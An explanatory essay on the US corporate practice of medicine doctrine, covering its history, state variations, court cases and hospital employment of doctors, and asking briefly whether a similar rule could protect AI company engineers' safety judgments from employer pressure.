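# The corporate practice of medicine doctrine, and whether a similar rule could protect safety judgments at AI companies

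## What does the corporate practice of medicine doctrine forbid?

The corporate practice of medicine doctrine is US state law that bars lay entities (people and companies without a medical licence) from practising medicine, employing physicians to do so, or controlling their clinical decisions. The rule and its exceptions vary by state, and some states have only the ordinary requirement that doctors hold a licence. The doctrine's stated purpose is to protect professional judgment, meaning decisions that a qualified person makes by the standards of the profession and not on an employer's instruction.

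Engineers and researchers at AI companies can face a similar conflict. They judge whether an AI system is safe enough to train further, use or release, and their employer may lose money if they decide it isn't. Whether a rule like the medical one could protect these safety judgments depends first on what the medical rule forbids.

### One clinic in two states

Suppose an investor with no medical licence wants to open a clinic, hire ten doctors on salary and fix every appointment at twelve minutes.

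The plan is unlawful in California. Under the Medical Board of California's guidance, *Information Pertaining to the Practice of Medicine*, lay people may not own or operate a business that offers patients evaluation, diagnosis, care or treatment. Only a licensed physician may decide how many patients a doctor must see in a given period or how many hours a doctor must work. The board considers a lay person who decides either one to be practising medicine without a licence. The investor cannot make the plan lawful by appointing a doctor as "medical director", because the board prohibits physicians from holding that title in a practice they do not own. It gives the example of a spa that sells Botox injections and laser hair removal. The ten doctors would also be breaking the law by aiding and abetting the unlicensed practice.

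In Florida the investor can hire all ten. The Florida Board of Medicine's *Final Order* (2003) answered a New Jersey company that wanted to staff Florida emergency departments with employed doctors. The board found "no express or implied provision in Florida law" preventing this. The company's shareholders were about 121 physicians, only two of them licensed in Florida, but the board's reasoning did not depend on who held the shares. Florida still has no such doctrine for physicians, according to Physicians Practice's *A Florida MSO deal can cost your practice its clinic-license exemption* (2026). A clinic with lay owners may need a state clinic licence, and a licensed clinic must appoint a medical director, the same post that California's board forbids. The director's listed legal responsibilities include staff licences, patient records and referral contracts, but not appointment length.

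Florida probably allows the twelve-minute rule too, but this is less certain. The New Jersey company had told the board that its contracts would forbid it from making doctors depart from the local standard of care. That standard is the legal test for malpractice, which judges a professional's conduct by the accepted practice of the profession. A doctor who misses a diagnosis in a rushed appointment has to meet it no matter who set the schedule. Florida courts have also considered whether the employer interferes with the doctor's care of patients. *The Corporate Practice of Medicine and Florida's Prohibitions on the Corporate Practice* (Indest, 2012) cites a 1967 appeal in which the court held that the city of St. Petersburg had not practised medicine, because it had not interfered between physician and patient.

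If the investor hired ten optometrists instead, Florida law would prohibit the plan. Indest explains that the state bars lay companies from employing optometrists, and that its optometry board prohibits outside control over exam time limits and the number of patients. Florida has a similar ban for dentists. It is hard to find a principle that justifies protecting the length of an eye exam from business control but not the length of a heart patient's appointment.

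### The licensing argument

The legal reasoning behind the ban starts from ordinary licensing law and runs in four steps:

1. Only a licensed person may practise medicine.
2. A company cannot hold a medical licence.
3. An employee's acts on the job count as the employer's acts.
4. A company that employs doctors to treat patients therefore practises medicine without a licence.

Every state requires a licence to practise medicine. In California, under section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code, "any person who practices or attempts to practice" medicine without "a valid, unrevoked, or unsuspended certificate" is "guilty of a public offense". A company cannot get a licence because it cannot meet any of the requirements. *Be Not Afraid of Change* (Huberfeld, 2004) lists these as a degree from an accredited school, a state examination, an internship and residency, and physical and mental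 soundness.

Critics attack the third step, which relies on the law of agency (the rules on when one person's acts count as another's). Indest reports their argument that, by the same logic, an airline that employs pilots is flying without a pilot's licence. New Mexico's attorney general objected that if the doctor's acts pass to the company, the doctor's licence should too. Florida's medical board took much the same view in 2003 without spelling out the theory. It agreed that unlicensed practice is a crime but denied that a licensed doctor commits it by working for a corporation.

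The four-step argument is also too broad. A company owned entirely by doctors cannot take a licensing exam either, so the argument, taken literally, would outlaw medical partnerships that had merely incorporated. Legislatures had to pass separate statutes to permit them.

California's legislature addressed companies directly, so the state does not need to rely on agency law. Section 2400 of its *Business and Professions Code* provides: "Corporations and other artificial legal entities shall have no professional rights, privileges, or powers." The same section lets the state approve salaried jobs for doctors at licensed charitable institutions that do not charge patients for the doctors' services.

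A better defence of the ban concerns who should make decisions about care. In a meeting paper, the Medical Board of California (2011) held that anyone whose decisions affect care, even indirectly, should understand what they mean for its quality, have an ethical obligation to put the patient first, and be subject to the board's enforcement powers. Those powers include revoking a doctor's licence, but an investor who sets twelve-minute appointments has no licence to revoke.

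The ethical point rests on the idea of a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. Indest describes the doctor's relationship with a patient as close to fiduciary, whereas a company's directors owe their duty to its shareholders. A doctor who works for a company can therefore face a conflict between the patient's interests and the shareholders' interests.

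### The three prohibitions

Huberfeld, who wants to abolish the doctrine, identifies three prohibitions. A lay entity may not employ a physician to practise medicine, and it may not own or control an organisation that provides medical care. A physician also may not share professional fees with a lay entity (fee splitting), on the theory that someone not bound by the profession's legal and ethical rules should not profit from its fees.

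A state can have one of these rules without the others. Florida lets lay companies employ doctors but forbids fee splitting. Its medical board once applied that ban to a management company, a lay company that runs the business side of a practice under contract. The company took a set percentage of the practice's net income, regardless of what its services cost to provide. The board called this an illegal split but said a reasonable flat fee would be acceptable, and an appeals court upheld the decision, according to Physicians Practice. Oddly, an investor who owns a Florida clinic can apparently keep its profits, while one who only manages a doctor-owned clinic may not take a percentage of its net income.

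Some of these rules are in licensing and company statutes, and the rest come from interpretations by courts, attorneys general and medical boards. Those interpretations differ even where the underlying statutes look similar. The American Medical Association's 2015 *Issue brief* describes two rulings from 1992. Alabama's medical regulators accepted a clinic that employed physicians because the contracts left every medical decision to the physicians. Louisiana's board concluded that a business corporation may employ physicians but breaks the law if it substitutes its own judgment for theirs.

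Doctors who want the benefits of a company can form a professional corporation, which state law allows to practise a profession, usually only if licensed members own most or all of it. California's *Corporations Code section 13401* defines it as a corporation that provides professional services, generally in a single profession, under a certificate from that profession's regulator. *Corporations Code section 13410* requires the corporation itself to obey the profession's disciplinary rules, which partly answers the worry about owners over whom the regulator has no authority.

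States differ on who may own shares in a medical corporation. In California, physicians must own at least 51%, and certain other licensed health workers may own the rest, according to the law firm Nelson Hardiman. Arkansas is stricter and requires every officer, director and shareholder to have a medical licence, according to the American Medical Association. Rhode Island lets physicians incorporate with dentists, psychologists, midwives and several other professions. None of these three states lets unlicensed investors own shares, but every state lets investors set up a management company, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund.

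### Penalties and enforcement

Medical boards are the most obvious enforcers, and their main power is over doctors. In *Steinsmith v. Medical Board* (2000), a California court quoted the board's statement that it disciplines physicians who let lay people or companies "use" their licences. The charge is aiding unlicensed practice, and the heaviest penalty is loss of the licence. In North Carolina, only licensees of the state medical board may own medical practices, and the board's *On the podcast* (2026) describes investigations of doctors who help run practices that belong to someone else. DLA Piper's *Corporate practice of medicine enforcement* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports that the board handles an estimated 30 to 40 cases a year that are mainly about corporate practice.

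Lay owners also risk prosecution for practicing medicine without a license, which is a third-degree felony in Florida, though Florida does not count merely employing doctors as unlicensed practice. Courts may also refuse to enforce a contract that violates the doctrine, which can cost an investor more than a fine would.

State attorneys general can sue companies directly. DLA Piper describes two recent California settlements. The clinic company Carbon Health agreed to pay $4.5 million. The management company Aspen Dental, sued under the parallel rule for dentists, agreed to $2 million in civil penalties, $300,000 in restitution and 36 months of monitoring. Both cases also involved claims of misleading advertising or other consumer abuses, so these amounts were not necessarily for breaching the doctrine alone. In July 2026, Vermont added a statute that lets health care providers themselves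 sue over interference by hedge funds and private equity groups (investment funds that buy companies to resell them at a profit).

Punishing the doctor is an awkward way to restrain the company, since the doctor may have had little say in the arrangement. The Federation of State Medical Boards, an association of the state regulators, addressed this problem in a May 2026 report. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy's summary, *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence and Oversight of Clinical Decision Making*, the federation wants enforcement to target the people and entities that design such arrangements, without placing most of the blame on employed physicians. The report is model guidance that no state has to follow.

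### How many states have the doctrine?

All fifty states require a licence to practise medicine, so the doctrine exists in every state if it means only the licensing rule. The Source on Healthcare's *The Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2025) applies a narrower test and counts 33 states that interpret their licensing rule as barring nonprofessional corporations from employing physicians. That count does not measure how many employers are exempt.

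*A Doctrine in Name Only* (Zhu, Rooke-Ley and Fuse Brown, 2023) sorts the states by the size of those exceptions, using the law as of April 2023. Some states have a ban with narrow exceptions, and others have a ban with significant ones, for instance for hospitals, nursing homes or managed care companies. A third group prohibits only unlicensed practice. The categories don't account for enforcement, which the paper describes as dormant in some states. An investor's lawyer would want to know whether the state reads its licensing law as a ban, which employers it exempts, and whether anyone has brought a case recently.

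### Ownership, non-interference and anti-retaliation rules

The state laws protect doctors' judgment by different methods, and the differences matter for any attempt to copy them.

An **ownership rule** governs who may own a practice or employ its professionals. Arkansas, for example, requires every shareholder of a medical corporation to hold a medical licence.

A **non-interference rule** lets an organization employ professionals but forbids it to direct or pressure their professional judgment. Under California's rule, certain clinics and hospitals may employ physicians if they do not "interfere with, control, or otherwise direct" the physicians' professional judgment. Illinois requires a hospital and its employed doctor to sign a statement acknowledging a similar limit.

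An **anti-retaliation rule** forbids punishing an employee for a protected act, such as reporting a danger. Texas allows certain hospitals, many in thinly populated counties, to employ physicians but not to discipline them for reasonably advocating for patient care.

A legislature can combine an ownership rule with a non-interference rule. *SB 1222*, a Florida bill by State Senator Powell (2023), proposed both, and its non-interference rule extended to a doctor's hours of practice. The bill died in committee.

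Under an ownership rule, a regulator can object to an investor's plan for a clinic with twelve-minute appointments before the first patient arrives. The objection is based on who holds the shares and pays the salaries, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that twelve minutes is too short.

Under a non-interference rule, someone has to decide whether the length of an appointment is a matter of professional judgment. California's medical board says it always is. Hooper Lundy reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards would object only to time or volume limits that prevent adequate care. The Illinois statute defines professional judgment by reference to the care of "a particular patient at a particular time", so an employer could argue that the definition doesn't cover a timetable for the whole clinic.

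An anti-retaliation rule would leave the timetable in place. It would protect only a doctor who complained that twelve minutes was unsafe and could connect a later punishment to the complaint. The federation lists retaliation among its examples of improper interference, so a broad enough non-interference rule might also protect that doctor.

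## Why did states adopt the doctrine, and do the reasons hold?

Before the Second World War most American doctors worked alone or in small partnerships, and patients paid them directly, usually in cash. A few doctors worked for employers such as railroads, treating the workers and sometimes their families, according to the LSU Law Center's *The Changing Nature Of Physicians’ Practices*. Fraternal lodges and employee associations also hired doctors to treat dues-paying members.

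Hampton (1998), in *Resurrection of the Prohibition on the Corporate Practice of Medicine*, traces the doctrine to the American Medical Association's ethics codes, which in effect stopped doctors from taking salaries from lay organisations or splitting fees with them. Around 1900 the profession's leaders feared that companies would control how doctors treated patients and how much doctors earned. Critics think the worry about earnings explains the doctrine better than concern for patients does.

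### The lawyers' case of 1910

According to the LSU Law Center's *Corporate Practice of Medicine*, the laws against companies practising medicine date from the 1920s and 1930s and evolved from laws against companies practising law. A New York decision about lawyers contains most of the reasoning that courts later applied to doctors.

The Co-operative Law Company sold legal services to subscribers through salaried lawyers. Its directors chose the lawyers and supervised the fee schedule. After New York made it a crime in 1909 for a corporation to practise law, the company asked for approval under an exception in the statute. The New York Court of Appeals refused in *Matter of Co-Operative Law Co* (1910). The judges reasoned that a company could not practise law because it could not pass the bar examination or take the oath, and that hiring lawyers to practise for it was an evasion. They also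 argued that a lawyer on the company's payroll would take directions from the company instead of the client, and that the company might be run by laymen interested only in profit. A court could disbar a dishonest lawyer but had no similar remedy against the company.

The judges treated it as settled that a company could not practise medicine by hiring doctors, citing their own 1908 decision against the Woodbury Dermatological Institute. They wrote that a company likewise could not practise law through employees. Courts therefore used the rule for medicine to support the rule for law, as well as the reverse.

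That 1908 decision already contained an exception for hospitals. Willcox (1960), in *Hospitals and the Corporate Practice of Medicine*, explains that the New York court read a ban on unregistered "persons" as covering companies, except for nonprofit hospitals and similar bodies that the legislature had authorised to provide care. Willcox was general counsel of the American Hospital Association, which had an interest in a narrow rule. He thought the comparison with lawyers was weak because a hospital has to bring specialists, nurses and technicians together around one patient, and legal practice had no similar institution.

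### Dentists, clinics and opticians

Edgar R. Parker, a California dentist who had legally changed his first name to "Painless", managed a chain of dental offices through several companies. Associated Dental Supply, which had no dentists among its directors, leased the offices and equipment to a company called Painless Parker Dentist and sold it supplies. The offices sent all their takings to the supply company, which paid the rent and the dentists' salaries and kept the rest.

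The state dental board suspended Parker's licence for five years, chiefly for helping an unlicensed company practise dentistry. Parker answered that the companies handled only the business side. In the California Supreme Court's *Painless Parker v. Board of Dental Exam* (1932), the majority rejected that distinction because business and professional decisions overlap. The majority also argued that if a lay owner could run the business free of dental regulation, the owner could break every professional standard without penalty, and the employed dentist would plead that the owner was responsible.

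The majority were less convincing about who was in charge. They found that Parker "unquestionably dominated" the companies, but also reasoned that the companies might hire unsuitable dentists against his wishes. His wife was a controlling shareholder of the supply company. The Parker chain may have had other faults, but it is a poor example of outside investors overruling a professional.

In 1936 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a for-profit company, United Medical Service, to stop practising medicine. The company had opened a Chicago clinic in 1933 and advertised its low, fixed fees in newspapers. Licensed doctors provided all the care, and the court did not find that they had treated anyone badly. It relied on the licensing argument and added that the learned professions were not open to commercial exploitation.

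California went further two years later. Pacific Health sold contracts to people in good health and paid their medical bills if they fell ill, as long as they used a doctor from its approved list. The doctors worked outside the company's offices and earned fees, not salaries. Today this would look like ordinary health insurance with a network of doctors. In *People v. Pacific Health Corp* (1938), a majority of the California Supreme Court still held that the company was practising medicine, because a doctor's loyalty would be divided whether the company paid by salary or by fee. Three justices dissented. They pointed out that everyone in the dispute agreed that some such service was needed, particularly by people on low incomes, and thought courts should not block it unless the legislature told them to.

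Oregon's leading case concerned eye examinations. Standard Optical employed an optometrist in each of its shops in Eugene and Klamath Falls. It paid the one in Klamath Falls $600 a month, set the price of glasses from its head office in Salt Lake City and could dismiss the optometrist at any time. The company's witnesses insisted that it never interfered in professional work. In *State Ex Rel. Sisemore v. Standard Optical Co* (1947), the Oregon Supreme Court accepted that there might have been no direct interference but still ruled against the company. The court reasoned that an optometrist whose job depended on selling glasses could not be independent, though it did not identify a customer who had bought glasses unnecessarily.

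### Hospitals and the licensing argument

Taken literally, the licensing argument would also stop hospitals from employing doctors. Willcox quotes a former New York City hospitals commissioner, who said that if employing a doctor counts as practising medicine, then the federal government, every state and hundreds of cities and counties practise it, along with universities and churches. Courts did not want to close those hospitals, so they needed a reason to treat them differently from United Medical Service.

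The licensing statutes do not supply one. They typically provide that no "person" may practise medicine without a licence. Willcox argues that if a company is not a "person" who can apply for a licence, the natural reading is that it is not a "person" whom the ban covers. A court can avoid that reading only by giving the word two meanings in the same statute. In his view, the Illinois judges did something close to this in 1936, when they held that the statute's penalties did not apply to companies but indicated elsewhere in the same opinion that the section containing those penalties forbade the clinic to practise.

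Legislatures have sometimes barred companies from holding a professional licence while letting them employ people who hold one. In *People ex rel. State Board of Examiners of Architects v. Rodgers Co* (1917), the Illinois Supreme Court considered a statute that denied companies an architect's licence but expressly let them employ licensed architects. In Iowa, a single section of the law prohibited practising medicine or embalming without a licence, but the state's supreme court condemned corporate practice of the healing arts and allowed companies to employ embalmers.

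Courts that wanted to ban corporate clinics therefore needed a policy reason, except in the few states whose legislatures had explicitly banned them. In the Pacific Health case, the California Supreme Court majority reasoned that the main evils came from the conflict between a doctor's professional obligations and the employer's profit motive, so the objections might well not apply to nonprofits. This reasoning allows an exception for charitable hospitals, but it also means that a company's inability to hold a licence no longer supports the ban, because a charity can't hold one either.

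### Divided loyalty

A doctor who owns a practice has a profit motive too. The Klamath Falls optometrist received a salary, but an optometrist who owned the shop would have earned money from every sale. The Mercatus Center's *Corporate Medicine* index, which ranks states by how far they restrict health care businesses, questions whether doctors' clinical decisions were ever free of financial considerations.

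But an employee risks more than an owner by putting the patient first. An owner who advises against new glasses loses the profit on one pair, while an employee who keeps giving that advice may lose the job. An owner can also choose to earn less for the sake of better care, and an employee can't make that choice for a company. The loyalty argument therefore holds as an argument about dismissal and other pressure from an employer, but it gives no reason to think that doctors who own their practices are indifferent to money.

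The courts applied the argument unevenly. The Oregon Supreme Court accepted "company doctors", "company engineers" and "company lawyers" because they serve a single employer and do not offer their services to the public. The California majority also excused employers who provide care for their workers, because it thought such employers have an interest in the workers' health. But those employers may also want injured workers back on the job quickly, and they pay the doctor who decides when that is safe, so the conflict could easily be worse there than in an optician's shop.

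The Oregon distinction complicates the case for extending the doctrine to AI companies. An engineer who judges whether a model is safe to release is a company engineer in the court's sense, with no patient or client outside the firm. A bad decision could harm a great many people, but the engineer has no professional relationship with any of them, and the courts wanted to protect the loyalty that grows out of such a relationship.

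### Lay control of treatment

Licensing would be pointless if an unlicensed manager could overrule the licensed doctor. Even Willcox, who wanted hospitals to be free to employ doctors, accepted that a ban on unlicensed practice implies a ban on lay control of diagnosis and treatment. He took the argument no further, so protecting a doctor's hours or method of pay from lay interference would need another justification.

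The Parker majority thought that no such line existed, and the twelve-minute appointment supports their view. Their view is less persuasive for the lease or the accounting system, because a court can often tell which business decisions affect treatment and which don't.

Willcox believed that public and community hospitals posed no danger of lay interference in treatment, and he knew of no suggestion that such interference had been a problem. Neither he nor the courts that disagreed with him offered data. Evidence on how patients fare under different owners came much later.

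Lay control is a good reason to forbid interference, but it justifies a ban on employment only if interference is too hard to catch in other ways. The Standard Optical case best illustrates how that could happen. The company did not need to order anyone to sell more glasses, because an optometrist it could dismiss at any time would know what it wanted. A rule against employing optometrists would have covered this pressure, which a rule against giving them instructions would have missed. The Oregon judges may have been right about how the optometrist would behave, but they inferred it from the terms of the job and did not examine the prescriptions.

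### Commercialisation

Courts repeatedly warned against the "commercialisation" or "exploitation" of medicine, but Willcox complains that they never made clear what those words meant. Exploitation could mean underpaying doctors, but he replies that the licensing laws were not meant to stop doctors from accepting whatever pay they like. It could also mean pressing patients to buy treatment they do not need, which is again a concern about divided loyalty.

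Misleading advertising was a more definite complaint. The Oregon judges thought that Standard Optical's advertisement used warnings about the dangers of neglected eyes to sell glasses. But a state can forbid misleading advertisements whoever owns the business, and Painless Parker knew how to attract publicity without help from outside investors.

Some of what the profession called commercial was price competition. Oregon's optometry statute treated advertising the "lowest prices in town" as unprofessional conduct, along with making untruthful or impossible claims. The Chicago clinic had published its fees. Keeping the price of an eye examination from patients has a clear benefit for competing optometrists but no obvious one for the patients.

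### Did the doctrine protect doctors' incomes?

The best evidence for the critics' account comes from Washington, D.C. The Depression had made the cost of illness an urgent problem. Ward, in *United States versus American Medical Association et al*, reports that illness was 66% more common in families of the unemployed than in families with a full-time worker. About 2,500 low-paid government employees formed the Group Health Association and hired nine doctors, according to Time's *Medicine* (1939). Members paid in advance, and the doctors received salaries.

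This violated the American Medical Association's code of ethics. Federal prosecutors charged the association and its Washington affiliate with conspiring to obstruct the plan. They alleged that the two had threatened to expel doctors who worked for Group Health, kept other doctors from consulting with them and pressed local hospitals to refuse their patients. A jury convicted both organisations under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against restraints of trade, and acquitted the individual doctors whose cases it considered. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *American Medical Association v. United States* (1943). Time reported that the vote was 6 to 0 and that the fines were $2,500 for the national association and $1,500 for the affiliate.

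Group Health was a nonprofit cooperative owned by its patients, so it had no outside shareholders whose interests could conflict with theirs. It was similar to the organizations that the California majority had excused in 1938. The associations still tried to stop it. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that they represented doctors who wanted everyone in the profession to practise independently and charge a fee for each service. It is hard to explain their opposition as an effort to protect patients from the profit motive.

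The judgment left open whether a doctor's own practice counts as trade, and did not strike down any state's ban on corporate practice. The trial judge had told the jury that reasonable rules to maintain medical standards would be lawful, even if they incidentally hampered Group Health. The associations were guilty of organising a boycott, and their ethics code remained in use.

The code itself came under attack a generation later. Havighurst (2005) writes that the profession had consistently justified its restraints as quality assurance, but antitrust lawyers did not believe it. In December 1975 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, filed a complaint charging that the association's ethical principles unreasonably restrained trade, including by banning advertising. The FTC later found that the rules on contract practice had the purpose and effect of restraining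 competition from group health plans, hospitals and similar organisations. Its 1979 order barred the association from restricting doctors' payment arrangements with such organisations or the part that non-physicians could play in owning or managing them.

The American Medical Association argued that its guidelines were only advisory and that it had already revised them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit answered in *American Medical Association, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980) that the revisions had come only after the complaint, and it upheld the agency's findings. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, the association's lawyer said the agency had never objected to the association's new positions on contract practice. Justice Blackmun took no part in *American Medical Association et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1982), and the other justices split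 evenly, which left the lower court's judgment in force without setting a national precedent.

The order applied to a private association's ethics rules, so state legislatures and medical boards could still enforce the same ideas as law, and many did. The LSU Law Center argues that this legislation prolonged doctors' power in the market by keeping them in small partnerships, so that a new doctor could set up cheaply and did not have to compete with large firms. Doctors also controlled the standards by which the big insurers paid them, and the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid at first copied that system.

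### What defenders can answer

Hampton accepts that the doctrine had anticompetitive consequences and says the federal government undermined it for that reason. He still wants to revive it, because he thinks its decline let insurers finance care in ways that can influence doctors' behaviour and damage patients' trust. If he is right, a rule can raise doctors' incomes and still protect patients, and a regulator who looks only at competition will overlook that protection.

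Defenders can also point out that the association did not write the court decisions. Willcox, a critic of the doctrine, thought it unlikely that legislatures had passed licensing laws to shield doctors from competition. Judges in New York, California and Oregon worried about loyalty, a concern that makes sense whatever the medical societies wanted. The LSU Law Center, which blames the laws for holding back competition, also describes corporations doing much what the judges in 1910 had feared. After buying doctors' practices, they began to demand higher productivity and threatened to close practices that did not make a profit.

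The licensing argument and the objection to low prices still fail. But there is a serious case against letting employers use their power to dismiss doctors to influence treatment, particularly when the medical board has no authority over the employer. A nonprofit hospital that is short of money can exert the same pressure, so this case gives less support to a general exemption for nonprofits than the courts supposed. It most directly supports a non-interference rule. To justify an ownership rule as well, defenders would have to show what the early courts assumed, that pressure on employed doctors is common and that regulators usually can't detect it.

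## How did hospitals come to employ most doctors, and what safeguards came with the job?

Many states that forbid lay companies to employ doctors let hospitals do it. According to the American Medical Association, some of these states have statutes that exempt all hospitals, some have statutes that exempt only nonprofit ones, and others recognise an exception that is not in statute.

Courts that exempted hospitals used three main arguments, which the Illinois Supreme Court's *Berlin v. Sarah Bush Lincoln Health Center* (1997) sets out. Courts in Missouri and Nebraska rejected the licensing argument from the start. The Nebraska judges reasoned in 1905 that making contracts and collecting payment require no medical qualifications, so a company that does these things is not practising medicine. Other courts exempted nonprofits because a charity does not commercialise medicine, and a federal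 court approved Washington's Group Health Association for that reason in 1938. Courts in Florida, Kansas, New York and Texas relied on their states' hospital laws, reasoning that if a state authorises hospitals to treat patients, it must expect them to have doctors. This argument also covers licensed for-profit hospitals.

Legislatures also added exceptions. Illinois expressly lets health maintenance organizations (HMOs) employ doctors. HMOs provide care to members for a fixed payment in advance. Texas lets nonprofit health organizations employ doctors if the state medical board has certified the organization.

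### Berlin v. Sarah Bush Lincoln Health Center

In December 1992 Richard Berlin, a doctor, signed a five-year employment contract with Sarah Bush Lincoln Health Center, a nonprofit Illinois hospital. He could leave on 180 days' notice, but for two years afterwards he could not provide competing health services within 50 miles. In February 1994 he gave three days' notice and went to work at a clinic about a mile away.

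The hospital went to court to enforce the noncompete clause. Berlin used the licensing argument to claim that the whole contract was void. He relied on the 1936 Illinois decision against United Medical Service, and two lower courts agreed with him. In the state supreme court, the American Medical Association supported Berlin and the American Hospital Association supported the hospital.

Berlin never claimed that hospital managers had interfered with his medical decisions, and his contract denied the hospital any control over them except through its medical staff. He was using a rule meant to protect patients to get out of a promise not to compete. Noncompete clauses can affect professional judgment indirectly, since a doctor who would have to move away after losing a job has more reason to keep the employer happy. But the judges decided only whether the hospital could employ him and left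 the noncompete clause to the trial court.

The majority ruled for the hospital. They noted that the state's medical licensing law, unlike its old dental law, did not expressly ban employment by companies. The court had inferred the ban from the law's general policies in a 1936 case about a company that, unlike a hospital, had no licence to offer care to the public. State law defined hospitals as places for diagnosing and treating patients and required general hospitals to provide emergency services, which the majority thought implied a power to employ doctors. They saw no reason to treat for-profit hospitals differently.

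The majority also thought that the policy arguments for the doctrine did not apply to a modern hospital. A separate medical staff was generally responsible for the quality of care, which eased the worry about lay control. Corporate HMOs had changed the debate about commercialisation, and hospitals had their own legal duty to look after patients. The majority mentioned divided loyalty as a reason for the doctrine but did not answer it separately. The hospital's duty to patients is a partial answer at best, because a hospital can owe that duty and still press its doctors to work faster or refer patients in-house.

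Justice Harrison, joined by Justice Miller, argued in dissent that only the legislature could make this exception. Legislators had left the 1936 interpretation in place for sixty years. After the appeals court ruled for Berlin in 1996, the legislature renewed the licensing law until 2007 without exempting hospitals, although it had already written an express exemption for HMOs. Harrison added that hospitals could meet all their legal duties by giving independent doctors staff privileges (permission to treat patients there).

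The dissent has the better reading of the hospital laws, since a hospital can staff an emergency room with doctors it doesn't employ. But the legislature had never written the ban into the medical licensing law either, so the majority were narrowing a rule that earlier judges had made.

After the decision, Relias Media's *Some states let hospitals employ physicians* reported that 35 other states took a similar view. It also noted that the court had not decided whether the exemption covered other businesses, such as surgery centres and radiology clinics.

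### How many doctors work for hospitals?

The Physicians Advocacy Institute's *PAI-Avalere Health Report on Physician Employment Trends and Practice Acquisitions* gives the highest estimate, that 82.0% of US physicians worked for hospitals or other corporate entities in January 2026. Hospitals employed 59.7%, and companies such as health insurers and private equity firms employed 22.3%. Hospitals had added 181,200 doctors since 2018, and the other companies had added 71,800.

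The American Medical Association's survey gives lower figures than the Physicians Advocacy Institute's estimate, by 13 percentage points for hospitals and about 11 points for other companies. Garvey (2025), in *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before*, reports that 42.2% of doctors were in private practice in 2024, down from 60.1% in 2012. Another 34.5% worked in hospital-owned practices, and hospitals directly employed or contracted with 12.2%, for a hospital total of 46.7%. The remaining 11% or so were in other arrangements, including 6.5% in practices owned by private equity.

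A classification error may explain some of the difference for other companies. Many doctors own their practices through professional corporations. The Physicians Advocacy Institute's study may have counted some of these as corporate-owned, according to an editor's note in Becker's ASC's *Where have all the independent physicians gone?* The study could therefore have counted some practice owners as company employees, but this error is less likely to explain the difference for hospitals.

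The methods also differ. The American Medical Association asked 5,000 doctors about their own jobs, leaving out federal employees, doctors in residency training and anyone who cared for patients for less than 20 hours a week. Trilliant Health's *The Majority of U.S. Physicians Are Employed* (2026) explains that estimates based on ownership databases give each practice a single label, which may not match how an individual doctor works. Trilliant, a health data company, did its own count of 700,000 physicians and found 59.4% in hospital employment, very close to the Physicians Advocacy Institute's figure. But it used a broad test, counting every doctor affiliated with a hospital-owned organisation as an employee.

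The American Medical Association's *Generational trends underlie doctors’ move from private practice* shows that the survey's 42.2% includes doctors who work for a practice that other doctors own, so not all of them are self-employed. Estimates of the share of doctors employed by hospitals range from just under half to three-fifths, and on every estimate most doctors work outside practices that doctors own.

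State bans do little to explain where hospitals employ the largest share of doctors. Florida has no ban, yet Trilliant found that hospitals employed only 42.2% of the state's doctors, the second-lowest share of any state. North Dakota had the highest share, at 83.0%. Some of Florida's other doctors may work for companies other than hospitals, but Trilliant did not count them separately.

### Why doctors took the jobs

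The hospital exceptions made employment legal, but it was attractive mainly for financial reasons. In the American Medical Association's survey, 70.8% of doctors said the need to negotiate higher payment rates was an important reason for selling their practice. A hospital system that dominates a city has far more leverage over a big insurer than a practice with three doctors does. Large shares also mentioned access to costly resources and help with insurers' administrative requirements.

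Medicare, the public insurance programme, widened the gap. The American Medical Association estimates that Medicare's payments to physicians fell 33% between 2001 and 2025, after adjusting for the costs of running a practice. Hospitals receive an annual increase for inflation, but physicians get no comparable automatic increase. Medicare also pays more for the same service when a hospital outpatient department bills for it, because Medicare adds a facility fee. Trilliant cites studies that found payments about 78% higher for primary care visits. A hospital that buys a practice and bills its visits this way can earn more from the same doctors seeing the same patients.

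Private insurers also pay more for care from doctors employed by hospitals. Trilliant found that insurers in the Chicago area paid an average of $239 for an office visit with a hospital-employed doctor and $147 for one with an independent doctor.

Doctors' preferences also changed. The American Hospital Association, which has an interest in defending hospital employment, cites a 2021 survey in which more than two-thirds of medical residents ranked hospital employment first or second among practice settings. Only 6% favoured running a solo practice. The residents mentioned predictable income, support from a team and less administrative stress. A state that revived the ban on employment would still have to deal with these preferences.

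### Illinois: a rule against interference

In August 2001, less than four years after *Berlin*, Illinois set conditions for hospitals that employ doctors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Requirements for employment of physicians*, the hospital must sign the non-interference statement, and doctors it does not employ must periodically review the quality of the employed doctor's care.

An employed doctor who thinks the hospital has broken the rule can ask outside physicians to review the complaint. The reviewers have 30 days after gathering the information to report, and they can only make recommendations. The hospital may not retaliate against a doctor for requesting a review. The doctor can also ask a court for an injunction or reinstatement. The section does not provide for damages, though it leaves other common-law claims open. The state can also enforce the rule itself.

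The doctor must prove that the interference is unreasonable, concerns a clinical judgment about a particular patient, and harms the doctor's ability to provide good care. The statute also lists restrictions that do not count as interference, including those that follow from peer review (doctors' assessment of a colleague's work), supervision by licensed medical directors, and written religious directives. A hospital can also restrict referrals if the doctor reasonably judges that the restriction does not harm the patient.

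The first lawsuit under this rule apparently came in June 2012 from Robin Borchardt, an emergency physician in Rockford, Illinois, and president of the medical staff at Saint Anthony Medical Center. According to American Medical News' *Firing hinges on employed doctor's medical judgment* (2013), a nurse at the hospital came to him with abdominal pain. She did not want colleagues to see her as an emergency patient, and he did not think her condition was serious, so he ordered an outpatient scan. The hospital dismissed him weeks later.

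The dismissal letter called Borchardt's conduct a breach of contract. He had ordered a scan for someone who was not registered as a patient and had not charted her condition, and the hospital said it had warned him about similar behaviour before. Borchardt replied that no official policy required him to send every patient through the emergency department, and he believed the hospital encouraged emergency registrations because they led to higher insurance charges. He sought reinstatement and back pay from OSF HealthCare, the hospital's operator, which had supported the employer in *Berlin*. OSF denied breaking the law.

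Each side had a reasonable point. Choosing outpatient care for a patient is a clinical decision, but a hospital has good reasons to insist on medical records. Because the nurse got her scan, Borchardt would also have to show how the hospital had harmed his ability to care for patients. Dismissing one doctor may well make others more cautious, but that is hard to prove in court.

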